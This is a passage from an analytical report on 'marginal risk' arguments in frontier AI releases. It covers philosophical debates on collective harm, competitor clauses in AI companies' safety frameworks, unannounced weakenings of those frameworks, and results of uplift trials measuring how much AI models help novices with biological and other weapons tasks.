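Parfit withdrew this argument four years later in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft. He still says that the two shooters together act wrongly, but no longer that each acts wrongly judged by the actual facts. In his view, whether each deserves blame depends on what that shooter had reason to believe. A man who shoots without knowing about the other has every reason to think that he is killing someone. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each was wrong to agree, because his agreement made the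 other's shot more likely. If there was no agreement and each was certain that the other would fire, Parfit says only that they may deserve blame, depending on their motives.

Glover takes a similar view. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, summarizes his position as that an act that would truly make no difference isn't wrong, but people often overlook some of an act's effects. Glover isn't persuaded by the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?" As the philosopher David Lyons had argued, a fair version of the question has to include the circumstances. For the chemist, the question becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. There would be as much weapons research as before.

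Krueger's comparison with careless virus laboratories seems to directly refute the excuse that others would enable the harm anyway. In the comparison, a laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and it then learns that a second laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this news obviously doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

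He is right, but marginal-risk reasoning leads to the same conclusion. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a year is about 11.4% with one laboratory and 21.4% with both, so closing either one would lower the risk by 10 percentage points. The comparison therefore counts against a company that points to a rival's bad conduct without calculating how much risk its own conduct adds. The comparison fits accidents and loss of control better than misuse, because a criminal may need only one model.

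Biosecurity researchers sometimes reason at the margin. Williams and colleagues note that one more laboratory working with a virus that several others already study may seem to add relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen is harder to accept. They add that such research, unlike frontier AI, is strictly regulated.

Their asbestos example is closer to the problem of interchangeable models. A worker spends his career in five asbestos mines that don't protect him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. He would have avoided the disease only if at least four of the five had taken precautions, so each company can argue that its own failure made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each one liable, because they drop the usual test of whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct.

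Liability rules serve purposes such as compensating victims and giving companies a reason to be careful, so they don't settle what a single mine should have done. But the mine's excuse is weaker than it looks, because its operator learns only afterwards that the other four mines failed too. Some of its workers will also work in just one other mine, and its precautions determine whether they get cancer. A developer that cites a rival's model to justify a release is likewise making a claim about all potential misusers, including those who would never have found that model.

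### The costs of restraint

Restraint can do damage even when it prevents no harm. In one of Parfit's examples, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform is enough to raise the lift that will save them. A fifth person joins the four, although he could have saved ten other people elsewhere. His joining saves no one extra, and the ten die needlessly. A developer that withholds a useful model makes the same mistake if everyone who would have misused it uses another model instead.

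*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends this conclusion. It argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one person does, that person has no reason to make a futile gesture of cooperation, and the others are at fault.

This reply depends on the words "no matter what". If Glover's scientist takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research, and if he refuses on principle, he may shift opinion slightly the other way. Glover admits that most people have too little influence for this to decide the matter. A leading AI developer has far more influence, because its few close competitors watch what it publishes. Under a moving baseline such as DeepSeek's, a rival's release directly changes what a company may publish next. The other developers' conduct is then not certain, so the reply holds only for releases that nobody will react to.

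### Judging the single act

Many philosophers think people should answer for what their own acts change, not for what a group does. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, takes this position and shows that it can still condemn a purchase that will probably change nothing. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders, but every 25th leads him to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more birds to suffer, which comes to one bird on average. Kagan holds that the suffering of one factory-farmed bird outweighs the pleasure of eating it, so the purchase is wrong because of its own expected effects.

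Kagan avoids appealing to group duties because it is unclear what a group's duty requires of each member. He also rejects the idea that each of n participants is responsible for 1/n of the harm, since that share has no particular connection to the difference each person's act made. This objection also applies to Glover's principle of divisibility.

The average can mislead, though. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* reports Budolfson's argument that a buyer who learns about buffers in the supply chain may become confident of being far from the point where a purchase matters.

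The argument in that 2020 post would also help a developer whose model is much weaker than those already available, but not one whose model is close to the most dangerous of them.

An act's effects also include what it leads other people to do. Glover uses the term "spirals" for effects that feed on themselves, such as a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and so brings about further sales. Suppose a release adds 0.05 points of risk and has a 50% chance of prompting another developer to publish a model that it would otherwise have held back. That model also adds 0.05 points and has a 50% chance of prompting the next, and so on. The expected increase from the first release is

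0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.10 points

which is twice its direct effect. If the chance is 80% at each step, the total is 0.25 points. Even an exact duplicate of an existing model, with no direct effect at all, adds 0.05 points if it has a 50% chance of starting the first of these chains, perhaps by taking customers from a company that was holding back.

A release with good safeguards might instead draw users away from a more dangerous model, which would make its total effect better than its direct one. So the principle that a developer should answer for the effects of its own act still holds, but it no longer justifies comparing only the two models' capabilities. The developer also has to estimate how its competitors will react, and Glover warns that it is very hard to predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

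### A rule for everyone

The remedy for a collective problem may be a collective rule. Walsh argues that the collective is responsible for reducing collective harm, and that individuals have no obligation to change their behavior even when they could contribute something. Acting alone can also be dangerous. Glover gives the example of a country that disarms because it would be best if every country did, and is then destroyed because no other country has. Krueger partly agrees, since he directs his complaint about the failure to coordinate at marginal risk as an accepted policy, not at individual developers who reason this way.

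But someone has to establish the rule. Parfit points out that most political solutions need many people to cooperate, that each of them can leave the work to others, and that a solution may never come unless some are willing to do their share. In 1984 he also argued that a person who could have persuaded a group to do better ought to have done so. On that view, a developer that goes ahead with a release still has to work for a common limit. Anthropic's May 2025 policy combined permission to lower safeguards with a promise to press for regulation.

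Releasing a model while campaigning for a rule has two drawbacks. Glover's scientist could take the weapons job and keep opposing such research, but many people would think him a hypocrite and ignore him. Also, a later rule can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Dropping safeguards may also be unfair to companies that still keep them. Lyons compares shirking to leaving others to push a car uphill. Glover agrees that this is unfair, because the others have to push harder, but he rejects the same complaint against someone who stays home on election day, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. A company that wins customers by dropping its safeguards resembles the person who stops pushing, because it makes safeguards more expensive for companies that keep them.

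### What moral argument leaves open

None of these arguments supports treating a small contribution to a serious harm as zero. They are more compatible with the excuse that the harm would happen anyway, but only if the excuse is true and the act doesn't help make it true.

Some people would reject the excuse even then. Glover discusses a principle from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn: lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Someone who accepts this can refuse to supply a murderer even if another supplier is next door. Glover thinks the principle puts a person's own moral purity ahead of what happens to other people, and evidence about AI can't resolve that disagreement.

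For anyone who gives consequences some weight, the rest depends on facts: how many misusers would switch to another model, how competitors would respond to the release, what honest users would lose if the developer held back, and whether a common rule could be adopted in time to matter. A test result showing that two models are equally capable is a necessary start on the first question, but it doesn't settle any of the four.

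## What AI companies' safety policies allow

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test for severe risks and which safeguards those risks require. Some of these frameworks apply marginal-risk reasoning and allow a company to use weaker safeguards than it otherwise would if a competitor's model is as dangerous as its own and less well protected.

Williams and colleagues, writing for the London nonprofit GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), counted thirteen organizations with a framework in October 2025. At least six of them refer to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The six include companies whose references are vague. OpenAI has a section headed "Marginal risk", while Amazon only compares its models with public research and "existing tools", giving internet search as its example.

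### Six policies compared

Four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) have revised their frameworks since that survey. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) predates the survey. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, lists no newer version from Amazon as of September 2026. The Meta and Microsoft rows below give the February 2025 wording quoted by Williams and colleagues, and may be out of date because both companies published new versions in 2026.

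| Company and version | Trigger | What may change | Conditions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and marginal risk is part of the case for going ahead | The decision to continue development and deployment | Extra analysis; approval by board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Published risk report, with redactions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Safeguards required in that area of capability | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful rise in overall risk; still more protective than the rival | Public acknowledgment and supporting information |
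| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards, or similar models have no better security | Safeguards against misuse; security of the weights | Google judges the remaining risk acceptable, or the security adequate | – |
| Meta, February 2025 | The threat could occur without this particular model | Whether the model counts as "critical" | – | – |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models, give similar help | The capability level that Microsoft assigns to the model | – | – |
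| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools give similar help | Whether the model crosses a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks | – | – |

A dash means that the passage on comparison sets no requirement of its own.

Companies make the comparison at different stages. OpenAI first decides whether its model has a dangerous capability, and can then lower its required safeguards because of a rival's conduct. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether the model counts as dangerous.

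Outsiders will have more trouble noticing marginal-risk reasoning when a company uses it to decide whether a safeguard is required than when it uses it to lower a required safeguard. Lowering the safeguard departs from the company's published rule, and someone may ask why. But if the company finds that its model is little more helpful than existing open-weight models, the rule never applies, so the company has nothing to announce.

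When Google assesses a release that carries a risk of misuse, it considers whether other companies' safeguards are weak. It reasons that if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, the marginal risk of its own release is probably low. Its list of considerations for models that could speed up AI research omits this factor, which fits the substitution argument, since that argument applies only to deliberate misuse. For the security of model weights, however, Google allows comparison with other companies in both cases, and treats its security as sufficient if it matches what they apply to similar models.

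Some comparisons in these policies limit risk creep. When Google updates a model, it compares the new version with the last one that went through a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. Ten small improvements therefore count together, even if none would have justified a new assessment on its own. Anthropic similarly promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. In these comparisons, both companies use their own previously analyzed models as the baseline, so the baseline changes only after a new analysis.

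### Meta's "uniquely enabling" test

Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its "critical" category for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as a specific kind of catastrophic attack. A model met this test only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

Suppose an attacker needs one more piece of help, and either of two models could provide it. If both models are available, removing just one would not stop the attack, so neither is critical. This is the same situation as the earlier case of the two simultaneous shooters.

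The test would still work if every developer applied it correctly before release. The first such model would count as critical because nothing like it was on the market, so its developer would hold it back. The second would then be critical for the same reason. But once one developer releases such a model, by mistake or because that developer has no such test, other developers' comparable models no longer count as critical.

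A model that Meta did not rate "critical" could still be rated "high", a category that covered significant help toward a catastrophe. In 2025 Meta promised not to release such models externally. According to Zhu, the April 2026 version replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as more rigorous, which may be true in other respects, but it is more permissive on this point.

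Zhu also found that Meta had edited its 2025 framework in March 2025 without changing the version number. Among other changes, Meta deleted "match or" from the description of which models the framework covers, so that it applied only to models that exceed the existing frontier. Under this scope, the baseline moves with the frontier, and a model that is no better than its rivals needs no assessment, even if all of them are dangerous.

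Williams and colleagues note that Meta weighs the benefits of a release when its model is below the critical threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Companies that compare themselves with Meta can then weaken their own.

### How Anthropic's clause changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency." Its example was a case where a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped them, and AI would help to do so. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

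The October 2024 version had a much broader clause, which remained in the May 2025 revision. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower the safeguards it required of itself, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

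The justification changed along with the trigger. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to be free to use AI against a disaster that someone else was causing. In 2024 it argued that its own contribution would be small, and no disaster had to be imminent. The change was easy to miss because the clause was in a footnote and Anthropic's changelog for that version, which lists eleven notable changes, doesn't mention it.

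Anthropic's earlier policy matched each level of capability with required safeguards, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The gap between the two lists is large for the most dangerous capabilities. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For such models, Anthropic commits to applying protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to proposing policies for detecting and responding to these threats. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could neither trick the model into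 helping them nor steal it. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, a level meant to stop theft by states.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains how the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did without. It now begins with weaker safeguards for future models and adds stronger ones if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. Careless competitors lead to weaker safeguards under both policies, but Anthropic now only has to refrain from adding a safeguard, when before it would have had to remove one it had promised. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in use.

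### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic describes the difficulty as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on all developers. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could become less safe as a result. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

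In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also reports that, during two and a half years under the old policy, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Such evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.

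The US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND calls its highest security level "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

The last of these reasons is the most convincing, because nobody gains from a promise that can't be kept. The claim about pausing is harder to assess. It assumes that a pause would affect which company leads more than it would affect what the other companies do. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make this argument, and most companies probably think they are.

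### What version 3.4 requires

The current version, in force since July 8, 2026, keeps this structure. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. For each type of threat, the company analyzes the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards. It also promises to say when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

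More rules apply when Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. The report then has to cover four further subjects:

1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
2. how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
3. what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
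4. what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic decides for itself whether the risk is high and whether the role is major.

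Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the company's own risks are relatively low given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Other developers' risks are unavoidable for Anthropic only if nothing it does would change their conduct, but the policy lists setting an example as one way to influence them.

In an appendix, Anthropic describes three situations in which competitors' conduct would commit it to more:

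- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, for instance one that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
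- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The list leaves out the situation behind most marginal-risk arguments, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in that situation. One close competitor rules out the first situation on the list, and one careless competitor rules out the second.

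Risk Reports address part of the accumulation problem because they assess Anthropic's models together and also cover the industry as a whole. Comparing one release at a time requires neither assessment. But outside the situations in the appendix, no level of total risk obliges Anthropic to stop, though it has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

### GovAI's verdict on the change

Williams and Freund write that they first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but grew more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could retain the promise to pause and honor it, which would mean falling behind. It could retain the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in exchange, which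 is the option they prefer.

They also expect the change to have drawbacks. A company that hasn't promised to pause is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's may weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They conclude that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

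Anthropic still has the incentive that worried people about the escape clause, because a low estimate of marginal risk helps it justify a release. But the board and the trust must now read the argument and agree to it.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clause that applies if another developer develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. Its first framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability opens up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

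OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, under four conditions:

1. It can "rigorously confirm" that the situation has occurred.
2. It assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It remains more protective than the other developer and shares information to validate this.

These are the most detailed conditions any of the six companies attaches to such a permission. But OpenAI gives no number for a "meaningful" increase, and the clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the confirmation. A group of senior OpenAI staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

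OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary safeguard reviews. Whenever the internal group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models above the same thresholds and the public evidence on how well protected they are. The four conditions don't apply to this step, so OpenAI might accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without formally adjusting its requirements.

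OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline to assess a model's capabilities and a changing one to set its safeguards. It assesses whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so the assessment doesn't become more lenient as rivals release more models. However, OpenAI can loosen the safeguards that follow from the assessment in response to those releases.

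Fortune (2025) reported that several safety experts praised OpenAI for publishing the revised framework and for its clearer risk categories, while others voiced concern. Under the earlier version, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its part on accepting risk has no competitor clause and rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. However, OpenAI still uses the older framework alongside it, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

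### If every developer used the same clause

Requiring a company to stay more protective than its weakest rival limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but that limit can be very low. Suppose five careful companies each have safeguards that stop 90 of 100 attempts at misuse, and a sixth company's stop 20. (These numbers are invented, and real safeguards don't reduce to a single score.) Under OpenAI's fourth condition alone, all five could go down to 21. Under Google's approach to security, where matching is enough, they could go down to 20.

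The companies can't keep weakening their safeguards by using the clause on one another, because the weakest company has no weaker competitor to cite. The fourth condition therefore prevents an endless series of cuts among companies that judge each other correctly. The minimum level of safeguards falls only when a less careful developer enters the market or the weakest company cuts its safeguards for reasons unrelated to the clause. If a newcomer's safeguards stop 5 attempts, the other companies may weaken theirs until they stop 6.

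Once a rival publishes the weights of a model with High capability, anyone can strip out its refusals, so almost any safeguard is more protective than the rival's. The requirement to stay more protective is then easy to meet, which leaves the condition on overall risk as the only real limit on how far a company can weaken its safeguards.

Mistakes about a rival's safeguards can also restart the spiral. Suppose two companies each stop 50 attempts, but each underestimates the other by 10 and is content to stay one point ahead. The first believes its rival stops 40, so it cuts its own safeguards to 41. The second thinks the first stops 31 and cuts to 32. The next cuts bring them to 23, 14 and 5. At every step, each company can truthfully say it believed it was the more protective. This is presumably why OpenAI demands rigorous confirmation and promises to share information. The spiral stops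 if either company learns how many attempts the other really stops.

The condition on overall risk has the same weakness as any limit on single steps. Each of the five careful companies can find that its own cut adds no meaningful risk, given what the others have already done, and the clause makes no one responsible for adding up the five cuts.

### Checking a rival's model

How well this works depends on what a company can find out about its competitors. Williams and colleagues observe that the frameworks don't explain how the companies make these assessments or deal with the difficulties.

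Companies struggle to assess the risks of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter set of safeguards although tests were inconclusive about whether the model needed them. A company has much less access to a rival's model. If it adds safeguards when it is unsure about its own model, then to be consistent it should also keep its safeguards when it is unsure about a rival's.

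A rival's safeguards may be even harder to judge. Two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs, and an outside tester won't see everything that protects the model. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone a rival's. They also expect bias, because a company under competitive pressure has reasons to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rival's.

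Open-weight rival models are an exception, because anyone can download them, test what they can do and see how quickly their refusals can be removed. A company could plausibly meet OpenAI's standard of rigorous confirmation for these models. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how securely to guard it, but is less clear about other safeguards.

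For closed models, the rivals would have to cooperate. This is possible, as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025, but companies have little reason to help a competitor show that their safeguards are weak.

A company that is open about reducing its safeguards may also increase its legal risk. Williams and colleagues think a company could face a stronger liability case if it recognizes a risk, protects against it and later weakens the protection because of a rival. It could hardly claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable. Acknowledging an adjustment, as OpenAI must, would put the evidence on record, so the company has a reason to prefer the route that involves no announcement.

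### Changes that companies don't announce

The policies themselves can weaken a little at a time. Zhu measured how much of this a reader could learn from the companies' own explanations. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments, such as a promise to test for a certain danger or to let outsiders check the results, through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences. Zhu then checked whether the company's changelog or announcement would have told a reader which commitment had changed and in which direction.

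The eight revisions that came with some explanation contained 392 material changes. The companies said nothing about 118 of these, and for another 134 they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the remaining four revisions and published no explanation for them.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies announced 70% of the weakenings only vaguely or not at all, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. They said nothing about 33% of the weakenings and 30% of the strengthenings, so the difference comes mostly from vague announcements.

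The counts involve a lot of judgment. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed the results, and no other person coded the documents independently. When two other Claude models repeated part of the work, they agreed with Zhu about three-quarters of the time on whether a company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all. Anthropic, which makes all of these models, is one of the companies in the study.

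Zhu classes OpenAI's competitor clause as a weakening that the company did announce, as item 11 in its changelog. The changelog doesn't mention a footnote that also relies on a comparison. Under that footnote, a model that OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think that its capabilities have risen significantly.

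The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety policy let the company consider marginal risk relative to competitors when making deployment decisions. Zhu classes this as a weakening too, and found that the company's announcement did not fully identify any of the 17 weakenings in that revision. Williams and colleagues trace the idea to the previous version, in which Google DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The later version is more specific about what a competitor's weak safeguards can justify.

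Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its implied promise to pause, but in its announcement of version 3.0 it identified 58 of the 86 material changes only in part or not at all. It has published marked-up comparisons for five of its eight revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only the current text of a safety policy treats every unannounced change as the new baseline. The standard for judging a release can then drift in the same way as the risk.

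### Permission and use

A policy that allows a company to lower its safeguards does not show that the company has done so. The two GovAI analyses and Zhu's study do not describe any case in which a developer invoked a competitor clause, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not reduce any of its existing safeguards when it rewrote its policy.

That is weak evidence that nobody has done so. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to make such a decision public, so their silence is some evidence if they keep that promise. Silence is much weaker evidence for companies that make the comparison while deciding whether a model is dangerous. A developer can also reason about marginal risk without invoking any clause, as OpenAI did when it compared its gpt-oss models with those already available. Such reasoning is most likely to appear in the report a company publishes with a model, and Zhu's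 study left those reports out.

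## Experiments that compare a model with what is already available

Researchers mostly use two kinds of experiment to find out what a model adds. In an uplift trial, they give one group a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well the groups do on the same task. In a benchmark comparison, they ask a new model and already released models the same questions and compare the scores.

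An uplift trial compares the model with a world without AI, so its baseline is nearly fixed. It can still shift, because organizers can block chatbots but can't remove all the AI-written text on the internet. In a benchmark comparison with released models, the baseline changes as new models come out.

Trials also take longer than benchmarks. A researcher who helped run a trial notes, in a post published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), that a rigorous one can take many weeks. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment, so the evidence they have when they decide on a release is more likely to come from benchmarks.

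### Early studies of attack planning

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial on whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Both trials included a comparison with what was already available, which Kapoor and colleagues found missing from most earlier studies of misuse.

Matthew Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes how RAND recruited 15 groups of three people and asked each group to plan an attack in one of four scenarios. Every group could use the internet. In each scenario, one group also had a chatbot, and another had a different chatbot. RAND found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. Walsh thinks RAND may have overstated this result because it studied only planning. With 15 groups, RAND was unlikely to detect anything smaller than a very large effect.

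OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an experiment with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists in that half had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

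None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many at once. The difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false alarms, but in a test for dangerous abilities, missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

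### Novices in a laboratory

People who can write a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a study in which employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 153 novices. Its two funders were the Frontier Model Forum and the foundation Sentinel Bio, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

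The novices, mostly undergraduates, worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

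Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

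The other measures mostly favored the group with AI:

- It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance.
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.
- The group with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
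- It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered.

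The tasks were much harder than the organizers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. According to METR, the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial can't show that the uplift was zero. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, a fault later models may not share. The models available at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available in the last weeks, and developers have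 since released several stronger generations.

### Trials on paper and on screen

Models of the same generation helped novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the best results the models could produce.

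Both trials used the internet without AI as their baseline, but one found a large effect and the other found no effect distinguishable from chance. Measured marginal risk therefore depends on the task as well as the baseline. Problems solved on a computer don't test manual skill, which limited both groups in the laboratory.

A newer trial, from July 2026, covers more types of weapon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 people who had little relevant education. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which involved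 AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted an increase as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a new test.

These requirements make false alarms unlikely but make it easier to miss a real increase, which OpenAI had warned was the worse error. In the chemical plans, for instance, the model's help with the non-scientific parts of a revised plan came close to the limit but didn't count. The trial also measured only planning, since nobody could carry out the plans.

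### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (gpt-oss) in August 2025 and published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on August 5. The paper estimates how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model and compares that with models already available. OpenAI gave the comparison extra weight because it could do little about the model after releasing it.

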